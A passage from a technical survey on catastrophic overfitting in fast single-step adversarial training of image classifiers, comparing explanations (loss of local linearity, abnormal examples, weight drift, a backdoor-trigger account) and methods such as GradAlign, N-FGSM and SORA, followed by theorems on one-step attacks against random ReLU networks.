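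They also explain why FGSM training works at first. They prove that in a wide single-layer network with random initial weights, gradient alignment is at least 0.5 for any perturbation budget ε, and close to 1 when ε is small relative to the image. Their residual network started with an alignment of 0.85. FGSM is therefore effective early on because the network is nearly linear, but training later destroys that linearity.

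### Attacks that lower the loss

Adversarial perturbations are meant to raise the loss, but *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024) reports that one-step perturbations lower it for some training images. The paper calls the resulting images abnormal adversarial examples. Their number is closely tied to catastrophic overfitting, and the paper proposes a penalty based on how many there are and how much the perturbation changes the network's outputs.

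Changing one number in the worked example, so that the margin is 0.3 − 16t + 180t², produces an abnormal example. The margin rises from 0.3 to 0.5 at the FGSM point, and the logistic loss falls from 0.55 to 0.47. As in the networks with label leaking, FGSM from the original input can lower the loss only if the loss is far from linear within the budget.

Abnormal examples are therefore an easily computed sign of curvature, but they do not directly measure vulnerability. With a margin of 2 − 16t + 180t², FGSM also lowers the loss, yet the margin along the line never falls below about 1.64. Conversely, in the original worked example, the network makes an error at t = 0.05 even though FGSM leaves the loss unchanged.

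Kim and colleagues report an extreme version of this effect. Their collapsed network classified 95.1% of FGSM images correctly, but it classified only 84.4% of all images correctly both before and after the attack. For roughly one image in ten, the attack therefore corrected a mistake the network had made on the clean version.

Lin's (2025) thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, which includes the work on abnormal examples, describes a feedback loop. A slightly distorted decision boundary produces a few abnormal examples, and training on these distorts the boundary further, which produces more. This would help explain why the collapse is so sudden. According to the thesis, the network learns "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which let it classify the training attacks correctly without becoming robust.

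Lin also argues that in catastrophic, ordinary and robust overfitting alike, the network memorises particular training patterns too strongly. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test images declines when training goes on too long. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had treated robust and catastrophic overfitting as separate problems, because a method that prevented catastrophic overfitting still left a slight decline from robust overfitting.

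Suppressing abnormal examples is not reliable in every setting. In benchmark results that a later preprint reproduces, a version of the method averaged 47.38% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it averaged 8.74% with a standard deviation of 11.65 points, which suggests some runs collapsed.

### Weight drift

Pan's (2026) preprint, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examines the collapse at a much finer time scale. Pan trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches (a batch is the group of images used for one weight update). In three runs, the collapse happened between epochs 19 and 21.

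Between two versions of the network saved 100 batches apart, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%. The cosine between the one-step perturbation and the PGD perturbation fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the direction of the training attack no longer indicated where PGD would find errors.

More frequent measurements showed that the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD dropped. This order suggests that the loss of linearity leads to the loss of robustness, not the reverse. Images with small margins also tended to lose robustness earlier. At the start of the period, the median margin was 1.02 for the images that failed early and 1.62 for the rest. This fits the margin bound, since a growing γ cancels a small margin first.

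Pan also kept a running average of the weights, and the averaged network's accuracy under PGD stayed between 44% and 46% throughout the collapse. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack at each point. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along the path. For weights saved after the collapse, accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, most sharply about 60% to 80% of the way along.

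Pan concludes that the training loss is almost flat in the direction of the collapse. Gradient descent therefore does little to bring the weights back, and training noise makes them drift away. On this view, the collapsed network is not a better solution to the training problem.

The interpolation supports the claim that a small change in training loss can accompany a large drop in robustness. It gives weaker support to the claim that the drift is random, partly because Pan trained with label smoothing, with a target probability of only about 0.6 for the correct class. If the interpolation used the same loss, its minimum is about 1.5, and guessing among ten classes gives 2.3. A 7.5% change in a loss of 1.9 is then about a sixth of the range between them.

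The path also starts from averaged weights, which may have a lower training loss than the actual weights had before the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw FGSM accuracy double during the collapse, which would normally reduce the training loss considerably. Even a weak slope can move the weights far if it keeps the same direction for hundreds of batches.

Pan's theory allows for this. The argument that a running average resists the drift assumes the drift has no persistent direction, which Pan says is not true of plain FGSM training. Kim and colleagues' network also recovered its robustness for about 25 epochs without intervention. That would be surprising if nothing in training could bring the weights back, although their network was trained with random starts and Pan's was not.

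### The backdoor account

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small pattern, or trigger, to some training images so that the network associates it with a class. A related technique adds class-specific patterns to every training image without changing the labels, so the network learns the patterns and does poorly on clean images. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that catastrophic overfitting is a weak form of this second effect, with FGSM perturbations acting as the triggers.

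In their account, a collapsed network has one pathway that responds to the image's content and another that responds to the perturbation. The perturbation contains a pattern that reveals the correct class, so the network can classify FGSM images correctly without being robust. This extends the older idea of label leaking and explains why accuracy can be higher on FGSM images than on clean ones. Near an image, the effect appears as a distorted boundary, but the distortion does not explain why the network predicts the correct class at the FGSM point.

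To test for the triggers, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and penalised the network when new perturbations resembled the average for their class. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, FGSM training with random starts ended with 0.00% accuracy under 50-step PGD. Adding the penalty raised this to 21.00%, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 14.76%. The penalty also prevented the collapse in a second one-step method, in another residual network and on CIFAR-100.

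Other measurements fit the trigger idea less well. Zhao and colleagues compared the distributions of perturbations for different classes. The distributions were clearly different early in training, when the network was stable, but overlapped almost completely after the collapse. A trigger that reveals the class should make them differ. They argue that the class-specific pattern is only a small part of a mostly uninformative perturbation, and that the overlap is a sign of the second pathway.

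Zhao and colleagues also found that perturbations within a class were less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training, although a common trigger might be expected to make them more alike. They suggest that PGD finds more meaningful directions, and that images of the same class share these directions. As evidence of a trigger, they point instead to the network's predictions, which were more uniform within each class after FGSM training.

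Fine-tuning experiments give some further support. Backdoor defences often retrain a network briefly on clean data, and Zhao and colleagues tried this on collapsed networks during adversarial training. Fine-tuning all the weights on clean images for one epoch led to stable training in all three runs, but fine-tuning only the first layers failed in all three. They caution that the collapse tends to return after such repairs.

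### Comparing the explanations

Much of the evidence for these accounts comes from experiments in which researchers identify a property of collapsed networks, penalise it during training and find that the collapse does not happen. This links the property to the collapse but cannot establish which property comes first. Penalties on abnormal examples, class-specific perturbations and unusually large weights have all prevented collapse in at least some settings, and each may work because it also limits curvature.

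*Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) attributes the collapse to differences between the internal activations that clean and adversarial images produce. Changing these differences during training could either reduce the collapse or cause it, which is stronger evidence than prevention alone. The paper also claims that adding random noise to collapsed models gives the best accuracy on both clean and adversarial images. As with other randomised defences, that claim depends on whether the attack takes the noise into account.

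The accounts also differ on where in the network the collapse happens. Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced it to one filter in a four-filter network. Zhao and colleagues found that some weights in collapsed networks lay far from their layer's average, and that penalising these outliers kept training stable, whereas limiting the overall size of the weights did not.

Pan found that the change in weights was concentrated in the later layers but not confined to a small part of the network. In one collapsed network, accuracy under PGD had fallen from 40.9% to 4.3%. Restoring the groups of weights that had changed most, about a fifth of the total, raised it only to 13.3%. Restoring a random selection of the same size lowered it to 1.0%. Repairing a few filters is therefore unlikely to be enough in large networks.

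These findings are compatible if training can create the same curvature in different ways. A network with four filters can create it in only a few ways, while a residual network can spread the change over many layers. The loss of local linearity is the best-supported part of the explanation, because it appears in both the small and the large networks and, in Pan's measurements, begins before robustness falls. It is still unclear why it starts at a particular batch, and Pan found no epoch-level measurement that reliably gave a warning.

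### Attacks too weak to reveal the collapse

Even a multi-step attack can miss the collapse. In Pan's experiment, robust accuracy appeared to rise to 86% when measured using PGD with three steps of 2/255, but ten-step PGD revealed that it had collapsed. In the worked example, steps of the same relative size, a quarter of the budget, would have found the error. In a real collapsed network, gradient masking near the image can also keep a short attack from reaching a region where the gradient is informative.

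Zhao and colleagues tested a collapsed network with attacks of increasing strength. Its training method started each one-step attack from perturbations accumulated in earlier epochs, and the budget was 16/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 80.03% |
| 10-step PGD | 11.40% |
| 20-step PGD | 6.75% |
| 50-step PGD | 3.74% |
| AutoAttack | 0.08% |

Fifty steps of PGD can also be too few to reveal a collapse. Pan reports two collapsed runs of another one-step method at 8/255 that had about 25% accuracy under 50-step PGD but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. Both had about 92% accuracy on clean images, compared with about 80% for runs that did not collapse. Wong and colleagues detected collapses with five-step PGD on a single batch of training images, but Pan's results show that such a short test can miss a collapse.

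## Training methods that keep networks locally linear

FGSM training works while the network is nearly linear within the perturbation budget and fails when training destroys that linearity. Researchers have tried to prevent this failure by penalising non-linearity, adding noise to the training attack, adapting its step size, or resetting the weights when robustness drops. Some of these methods keep the network close enough to linear for a one-step analysis to be roughly right. Others only prevent the failure, and some of those work only on certain datasets.

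A locally linear model is not necessarily robust, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed with logistic regression. The margin bound requires both a small gradient and a small linearisation error γ, so methods that penalise non-linearity usually add a gradient penalty or train on FGSM examples.

### Penalising the linearisation error

Qin and colleagues add γ for the loss directly to the training objective. They minimise

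L(x) + λγ + μ|δ*·∇L(x)|

where δ* is the perturbation at which the linear approximation fits worst, and λ and μ set the strength of the penalties. The last term limits the slope of the loss, though only in the direction of δ*. In the worked example of catastrophic overfitting, a penalty on γ would have discouraged the curve that hid the error from FGSM.

Finding δ* takes several gradient steps, as in PGD, but Qin and colleagues needed few of them and report that training on ImageNet was five times as fast as PGD training. Their ImageNet network had 47% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Qin and colleagues reported 52.81%, and Croce and Hein later measured 52.84% under AutoAttack. Gradient masking would probably have caused a larger discrepancy, so this is good evidence that the network was close to linear. The method makes a one-step analysis more accurate, although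 training still takes several gradient steps to find δ*.

### Penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalise how much the gradient changes along the attack direction:

L(x) + λ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖₂²

Here z is a unit vector in the FGSM direction and h is a small distance. The difference between the two gradients is approximately hHz, where H is the Hessian, so the penalty measures curvature in that direction without computing the whole Hessian. It needs no adversarial examples, but it requires a second gradient for each input and double backpropagation, which means differentiating the gradients with respect to the weights.

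The formula can limit large gradients indirectly, although it does not penalise them. The cross-entropy gradient is close to zero where a network is confident and correct. If the gradient changes little within the perturbation budget, it stays small throughout that budget and the loss cannot rise far. This does not help with inputs where the network is unsure.

Croce and Hein measured 38.50% accuracy under AutoAttack for a CIFAR-10 network trained with curvature regularisation, compared with the 41.4% originally reported. The method therefore gives some real robustness, but less than that of Qin and colleagues. Curvature regularisation also checks only one direction and distance, while γ is a maximum over the whole perturbation budget.

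### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion combine one-step adversarial training with a penalty on disagreement between gradients:

L(x + δ) + λ[1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))]

where δ is the one-step perturbation and η is random noise within the budget. They call the penalty GradAlign. It pushes up the gradient alignment that they had seen collapse during catastrophic overfitting.

The cosine measures the gradient's direction but not its length. For logistic regression with two classes, the alignment is always 1 even though the loss is curved, and FGSM is still exact. High alignment suggests that one step goes in the right direction, but it doesn't bound γ, because the gradient could grow tenfold without changing direction. The penalty also compares only two points, and networks tend to be less linear in the attack direction than in random ones.

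*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same network and training schedule for each dataset. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, GradAlign reached 47.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, versus 37.28% for plain FGSM training. Because GradAlign also needs double backpropagation, it took 5,612 seconds to train, closer to PGD training (7,027 seconds) than to FGSM training (1,996 seconds). On Tiny-ImageNet it took 35,944 seconds, longer than PGD training.

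GradAlign does not always keep the network linear enough. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested it on PathMNIST, a set of small microscope images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. They tried five penalty strengths between 0.2 and 1.0, and accuracy under ten-step PGD never exceeded 8.65%. With a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 7.74% with a standard deviation of 10.83 points, which suggests some runs collapsed.

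Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient local linearity regularization to overcome catastrophic overfitting*, proposed a cheaper penalty called ELLE. It takes two random points xₐ and x_b within the budget and a point x_c between them, a fraction s of the way from xₐ to x_b. The penalty is

[ L(x_c) − (1 − s)L(xₐ) − sL(x_b) ]²

ELLE's penalty is zero if the loss is linear, and it requires no double backpropagation. In the comparison by Pan and Yao, ELLE took about half as long as GradAlign on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points over three runs. Teymourian and colleagues had more success with it on PathMNIST, where it reached 34.60%. However, the best penalty strength differed between datasets, and training wide networks often failed because the penalty became too large for the computer to represent. A direct penalty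 on non-linearity can therefore work where GradAlign fails, but only if it is strong enough to have an effect without making training unstable.

### Why a random start delays the collapse

Wong and colleagues start each training attack from uniform noise between −ε and ε, take an FGSM step of 1.25ε, and clip each feature's total perturbation to that range. They attribute the method's success to the variety of the resulting examples, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the random start helps because it makes the average perturbation shorter.

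If the noise does not change the gradient's sign, the effect on length can be calculated from u, a feature's random offset in the direction of the step. After the step and clipping, the offset is the smaller of u + 1.25ε and ε. This equals ε for 62.5% of features and is spread evenly between 0.25ε and ε for the rest. The average offset is 0.86ε, and the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is about 0.89ε√d, compared with ε√d for FGSM.

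On a linear loss, the random start weakens the attack, which raises the loss only 86% as much as FGSM does. On a curved loss, a shorter step can help because it is less likely to overshoot the region where the gradient is informative.

But the noise barely changes how far the attack goes overall, because thousands of random offsets average out. For a CIFAR-10 image whose gradient entries all have the same size, the average offset varies by only about 0.4% of ε between attacks. Training still tests the loss at nearly the same distance each time, so the network can learn to curve in a way that keeps the loss low at that distance. In the worked example, a step of 86% of the full length would still skip the errors.

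The results fit this account. Teymourian and colleagues found that random-start training gave 42.48% accuracy under AutoAttack with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, but 0.00% both with a wide network on the same data and with the 18-layer network on CIFAR-100. Kim and colleagues had also shown that a uniformly smaller budget did not prevent the collapse. A random start therefore often delays the loss of linearity but does not restore it.

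### N-FGSM and larger noise

*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) introduced N-FGSM, which uses more noise and does not clip the total perturbation to the budget. It usually draws the noise between −2ε and 2ε, computes the gradient at the noisy input and adds an FGSM step of size ε. Pixel values must still be in their valid range.

Away from the pixel limits, each feature's final offset lies between −ε and 3ε in the direction of the step and averages ε, so on a linear loss the attack is as strong on average as FGSM. The perturbation's ℓ2 length is about 1.53ε√d, over 70% more than with the random start of Wong and colleagues. Teymourian and colleagues object that if short perturbations alone prevented collapse, N-FGSM should collapse sooner. They attribute its success to the greater variety of perturbations.

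N-FGSM takes about a third as long as GradAlign because it needs no double backpropagation. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 comparison, it took 1,941 seconds and reached 47.77% accuracy under AutoAttack, only 0.22 points below GradAlign. It also worked at larger training budgets. When Teymourian and colleagues trained and tested CIFAR-10 networks at 16/255, N-FGSM kept 29.23% accuracy under ten-step PGD, while MultiGrad, another one-step method, fell to 0.00%.

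The step length still matters. With the usual settings, N-FGSM had only 18.84% accuracy under ten-step PGD on PathMNIST, and 1.90% under AutoAttack. Halving the gradient step raised the PGD figure to 37.08%, but the same change on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy from 48.73% to 39.84%. The suitable length can therefore vary by dataset, which suggests choosing it based on the curvature of the loss.

### SORA and adaptive step sizes

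Teymourian and colleagues choose the step length with a second-order approximation. Let g be the gradient at the start of the attack, s its signs, and g′ the gradient after a step of size α in direction s. The slope of the loss in that direction is ‖g‖₁ at the start and s·g′ after the step. If the slope changes at a constant rate and falls, the loss peaks at

α* = α / (1 − s·g′/‖g‖₁)

In the worked example, the margin's slope is −16 at the input and +16 at the FGSM point, where α is 0.1. If the attacker maximises the negative margin, the ratio s·g′/‖g‖₁ is −1 and α* is 0.1/2 = 0.05, where the margin is lowest. A linear loss has a ratio of 1 and no peak, so the attacker uses the longest allowed step.

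SORA avoids extra gradient computations by reusing those that training already needs. The attack supplies g, and backpropagation for the weight update supplies g′ if it continues back to the input. SORA keeps a running average v of the ratio s·g′/‖g‖₁ and uses it to set the step size for the next batch:

α* = 0.02/(1 − v), up to a maximum of 2ε

After a random start, SORA moves each feature by a random amount between zero and α*. Like N-FGSM, it does not clip the result to the perturbation budget.

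The constant 0.02 replaces the step actually taken, so the practical rule is no longer the exact optimum for a quadratic loss. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 8/255, SORA takes the maximum step whenever v is above about 0.68. On CIFAR-10, it did so almost throughout training. The second-order part therefore had almost no effect on the step size, and SORA behaved much like other methods that add noise. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.83%, compared with 43.95% for N-FGSM.

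The adaptive step was more useful on PathMNIST, where SORA reached 35.54% under AutoAttack. Removing the adaptive step cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing only the random variation between features cut it to 45.35%. This is stronger evidence for the second-order rule than for the paper's emphasis on varied perturbations.

Teymourian and colleagues stress that SORA uses the same settings on every dataset, but they chose two of those settings on PathMNIST. Changing the constant from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered PGD accuracy there from 45.56% to 19.90%. They also tuned several competing methods, including ELLE, a linearity penalty, which reached 44.21%. SORA's advantage over tuned ELLE is therefore mainly that it takes about half the time and uses a third of the memory. SORA was not always among the best methods. With a wide network on Tiny-ImageNet, it reached 14.31%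 under AutoAttack, compared with 16.58% for N-FGSM.

The cosine between the same two gradients, g and g′, also gives a warning of collapse. Teymourian and colleagues call it PertAlign. In one FGSM run, it began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD. Unlike GradAlign, PertAlign measures non-linearity in the direction of the attack, but SORA does not use it as a penalty. SORA adapts the attack to the curvature, so any gain in linearity comes from training on better-placed examples.

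### Resetting to averaged weights

Pan tries to recover if training loses linearity. The method keeps a running average of the weights and, after every epoch, tests the current network with ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy falls more than eight percentage points below its best value so far, the method replaces the current weights with the averaged ones.

The averaged weights are a useful fallback because they respond slowly to sudden changes. In the collapse that Pan tracked, the cosine between the one-step and PGD perturbations stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 for the averaged weights. A reset therefore returns the network to weights for which the one-step perturbation still points in roughly the same direction as the PGD perturbation.

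The reset also has to come quickly. In healthy runs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first bad epoch of every observed collapse it dropped by at least 9.6 points. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%. With a threshold of ten, the reset came one epoch later, after the averaged weights had deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%.

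Pan combines the reset with a new one-step training objective:

CE(z) + (a/B)‖Z − Z′‖₊ + b‖z − z′‖₂²

Here CE is the cross-entropy loss, z and z′ are the class scores for a clean image and its one-step adversarial version, and Z and Z′ collect these scores for a batch of B images. ‖·‖₊ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, and a and b set the strength of the penalties. Both terms penalise changes in the scores under attack, but neither directly measures linearity. In the worked example, the margin is the same at both ends of the FGSM step, so a penalty on the change in margin would be zero even though γ is 1.6. Without the reset, two of four CIFAR-10 runs with this objective collapsed.

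The accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255 were:

| Dataset | Pan's method | Best other one-step method | PGD training with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.45% | 50.10% | 50.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.15% | 26.64% | 26.90% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.47% | 19.88% | 19.77% |

Training took 1.05 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with about two hours for PGD training. The figures for other methods are Pan and Yao's released results rather than new runs. Pan chose the penalty strengths separately for each dataset and reports the CIFAR-100 search in terms of AutoAttack accuracy, so tuning may explain part of the 0.25-point lead over PGD training on CIFAR-100.

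The reset explains little of these results. It never triggered in the reported CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet runs, so the 27.15% comes from the training objective alone. On CIFAR-10 it triggered in one of four runs. None of the four collapsed, but Pan notes that with so few runs, this result is consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

Resetting at a fixed epoch, without using the PGD signal, raised the same run to 49.99%, which shows that the averaged weights themselves can help. They did not rescue plain FGSM training, where the average eventually deteriorates too and the reset reached only 38.34%. The PGD test can also miss a failure. One collapsed network had 59.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD on the held-out images but only 25.6% under 50-step PGD on the test set.

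The method avoids or repairs many collapses, but one-step training still needs a multi-step attack to detect when the one-step attack has stopped working.

### One-step and multi-step training under AutoAttack

Teymourian and colleagues compared the methods on an 18-layer residual network at 8/255. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over several runs. The second column is the number of gradient computations per batch, including the one that updates the weights but not the extra computation for the GradAlign and ELLE penalties.

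| Training | Gradients | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.42% |
| FGSM with random start | 2 | 42.48% | 0.00% | 1.03% |
| GradAlign | 2 | 42.49% | 20.67% | 0.77% |
| ELLE | 2 | 40.63% | 19.70% | 34.60% |
| N-FGSM | 2 | 43.95% | 21.75% | 1.90% |
| SORA | 2 | 43.83% | 21.56% | 35.54% |
| Two-step PGD | 3 | 42.30% | 20.72% | 40.84% |
| Ten-step PGD | 11 | 46.15% | 22.88% | 50.70% |

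On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, N-FGSM comes within about two points of ten-step PGD and does better than two-step PGD, which needs 50% more computation. On PathMNIST, the best one-step method, SORA, is about 15 points behind ten-step PGD and more than five points behind two-step PGD, so a second gradient step helps more there than any of the one-step refinements. Results on CIFAR-10 alone would therefore overstate how well one-step training works.

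Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation, but this depends on which version of PGD training they are compared with. On CIFAR-10, PGD training reached 44.33% without averaged weights and 50.49% with them. Averaging was standard for the one-step methods, so the second figure is the fairer comparison. The best one-step methods in the benchmark, NuAT and LIET, came close to that figure but did not surpass it, reaching 50.10% and 49.99% in about 40% of the time.

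The benchmark also partly hides collapses, because Pan and Yao keep the version of each network that did best under ten-step PGD on held-out images during training. Plain FGSM training therefore gets 37.28% in their comparison, although it ends at 0.00% in the experiments of Teymourian and colleagues. The higher figure describes a network selected before or despite the collapse, so it does not show that FGSM training had become stable.

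### How the gap grows with the budget

Comparing FGSM and PGD on the same trained network gives a practical test of whether a one-step analysis holds. Teymourian and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks at several budgets. Each cell gives the accuracy under PGD in percent, followed in brackets by how many points higher the accuracy under FGSM was:

| Training | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
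|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.19 (+37.98) | 0.04 (+91.29) | 0.04 (+58.03) | 0.07 (+49.26) | 0.04 (+41.14) |
| Random start | 71.76 (+0.71) | 62.72 (+2.05) | 41.89 (+7.40) | 24.40 (+13.77) | 10.64 (+19.53) |
| GradAlign | 71.61 (+0.41) | 61.64 (+2.20) | 42.04 (+7.70) | 23.44 (+14.47) | 10.49 (+19.16) |
| N-FGSM | 69.08 (+0.23) | 61.35 (+1.48) | 44.31 (+5.95) | 27.94 (+11.79) | 14.21 (+17.15) |
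| SORA | 68.97 (+0.44) | 62.72 (+1.23) | 43.97 (+7.81) | 28.45 (+11.95) | 14.17 (+18.75) |
| Ten-step PGD | 70.50 (+0.37) | 63.10 (+1.04) | 45.94 (+4.92) | 30.32 (+10.34) | 16.96 (+14.51) |

The collapsed FGSM network has 91.33% accuracy under FGSM at 5/255 but only 38.17% at 3/255, although the larger budget contains every perturbation in the smaller one. Teymourian and colleagues call this "epsilon overfitting" because the network has learned to resist only steps of certain lengths.

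For the other networks, FGSM overestimates accuracy by less than one point at 3/255, by five to eight points at 9/255 and by 14 to 20 points at 17/255. For the PGD-trained network, the gap grows about 39-fold between the smallest and largest budgets, while ε² grows 32-fold. Accuracy need not change in proportion to the loss, but this growth is consistent with curvature causing most of the error.

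The accuracy gap between training methods also grows. At 3/255, GradAlign is about one point more accurate under PGD than ten-step PGD training, but at 17/255 it is more than six points less accurate. N-FGSM falls behind PGD training more slowly, with the gap growing from 1.4 points to 2.8.

At every budget in the table, the gap between FGSM and PGD is smaller for N-FGSM than for GradAlign, even though only GradAlign penalises non-linearity. N-FGSM therefore seems to keep the network at least as linear as GradAlign does on CIFAR-10, in the directions that matter to an attacker, but its failure on PathMNIST shows that it does not do this on every dataset. SORA gives similar results on CIFAR-10 and keeps more robustness on PathMNIST. The random start also leaves the network nearly linear when it avoids a collapse, but it does not reliably avoid one.

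## Non-linear networks for which one-step results have been proved

The evidence that a training method keeps a deep network nearly linear is experimental and varies between datasets, but researchers have proved near-linearity for some simpler networks. In networks with random weights, near-linearity lets an attacker almost always change the output's sign with one gradient step. In one kind of trained two-layer network, it means that training against a one-step attack protects against every attack of the same size.

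### One step on a random two-layer network

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study a network with d input features and one hidden layer of n units:

f(x) = (1/√n) · sum over units i of aᵢ ψ(wᵢ·x)

Here ψ is an activation function such as the ReLU. The entries of each wᵢ are independent normal variables with variance 1/d, and each aᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has length √d, and the sign of f(x) determines the class. The attacker moves to x + η∇f(x), where η has the opposite sign to f(x), which is FGM with a suitable step length.

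For any fixed input, this step changes the sign of the output with probability at least 1 − p over the random weights. The step's length is at most a constant times √log(1/p), so relative to the input's length it shrinks like 1/√d. If ψ is smooth, the width n can range from a constant that depends on p to almost exponential in d. For ReLUs, n must be at least a constant times d log²d, and less than about exp(d^0.24). Daniely and Schacham proved in 2020 that many gradient steps succeed on ReLU networks with n much smaller than d. Neither result covers ReLU networks with widths close to d, or any network with width exponential in d.

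The proof has three steps:

1. The output is small. The n terms in the sum have random signs and largely cancel, so |f(x)| is about 1, although x has length √d.
2. The gradient is large by comparison. Its length is also about 1, so on the linear approximation the attacker has to move only a constant distance, |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖₂, to reach an output of zero.
3. The gradient barely changes over that distance, so the linear approximation is accurate enough to predict the change of sign.

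For ReLUs, the squared output and the squared gradient length both average ½, so the distance in the second step is typically about 1. An input with as many features as a CIFAR-10 image would have length 55, and the perturbation would be about 2% of that.

The third step follows from the curvature. For a smooth ψ, the second derivative of f in a direction u of length 1 is

(1/√n) · sum over units i of aᵢ (wᵢ·u)² ψ″(wᵢ·x)

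For any one direction u, each (wᵢ·u)² is about 1/d, and the random signs keep the whole sum near 1/d. The curvature can be larger in the most curved direction, but a bound that covers all directions is still only about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The earlier bound on the linearisation error, γ ≤ ½ε²K, therefore shrinks like 1/√d for a constant budget, while the change required for the attack to succeed stays constant. The gradient stays almost the same until the perturbation is comparable in length to the input.

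ReLU networks have no useful second derivative, so Bubeck and colleagues count units that switch on or off. A fixed perturbation of length R switches a given unit with probability at most R√(2 log d / d) + 1/d, which is about 7% when d is 3,072 and R is 1. To also cover perturbations chosen with knowledge of the weights, they check a fine grid of perturbations and show that at most 4d units switch between a grid point and its close neighbours. The theorem requires a minimum width because 4d is a small share of the n units only if n is much larger than d. The switching theorem for the sparsifying front end lacked this grid argument, so it covered only one small move by the attacker.

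Bubeck and colleagues tested 10,000 combinations of random networks and inputs at each size. With one hidden layer, a single step changed the output's sign every time once d and n were both above 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers also reached 100% success, but only at larger sizes. The search allowed values of η up to 20, which at d = 50 can mean a step longer than the input, so the success rate alone does not show that the perturbations were small. The smallest successful η stayed about constant, on average, as d grew, which is better evidence that they were.

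*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the two-layer result to more activation functions. As the width and input dimension grow, one step changes the sign of the network's output with high probability, and the step's length relative to the input's tends to zero.

### Deeper random networks

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, prove the result for any fixed number of hidden layers ℓ. For a fixed non-zero input, one gradient step changes the sign with probability at least 1 − p, and the step's length relative to the input is at most

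c₃ √(log(1/p) / d)

The theorem requires every layer, including the input, to have at least c₁(log D)^c₂ · log(1/p) units, where D is the width of the widest layer. Large networks meet this condition if each layer's width is at least some fixed power of every other layer's.

The proof follows the same three steps, but the bounds weaken with depth. With each hidden layer, the upper limit on the output doubles and the lower limit on the gradient halves, so the distance the attacker may need can grow fourfold per layer. Bartlett and colleagues bound the change in the gradient by adding up the effects of switching in each layer. Narrow layers make this easier because the perturbations within the budget can differ in only a few dimensions after passing through them, so the proof needs fewer grid points.

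The proof applies only to networks far wider than any real one, because the power of the logarithm in it is 240 for each hidden layer. The experiments, on networks with up to six hidden layers, are better evidence about practical sizes.

The number of layers also has to stay fixed as the input dimension d grows. Bartlett and colleagues show that if the depth grows as a suitable power of d, the output of a random ReLU network is essentially constant, so no attack succeeds, whether one-step or multi-step.

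### Why the attack theorems do not cover defended networks

One successful step is enough to prove vulnerability, so these theorems need no multi-step attack. But they don't cover networks trained to resist attacks. In terms of the margin bound, a random network of this kind has a small γ and a gradient that is too large for its margin. Adversarial training is meant to change the size of the gradient relative to the margin, and it may also change γ.

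The proofs assume that the weights are independent of each other and of the input. Training makes the weights depend on the data, so the terms in the sums may no longer cancel. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks keep their nearly linear behaviour. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the networks and found that this behaviour can disappear during one-step adversarial training. Bubeck and colleagues call it a challenge for theory to explain why networks trained this way still fail against multi-step attacks.

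Training does not always make a network less linear. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, measure how densely a network's linear regions are packed around the data. They prove that networks that represent their inputs in few dimensions have a lower density, and that this density limits how much the output varies over the data distribution. This connects learning to robustness, but the limit applies to variation over the data distribution, not to the worst case within a budget around one input.

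### A task on which linear classifiers cannot be robust

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, prove a result about defence. In their data model, each input is

x = Mz + ξ

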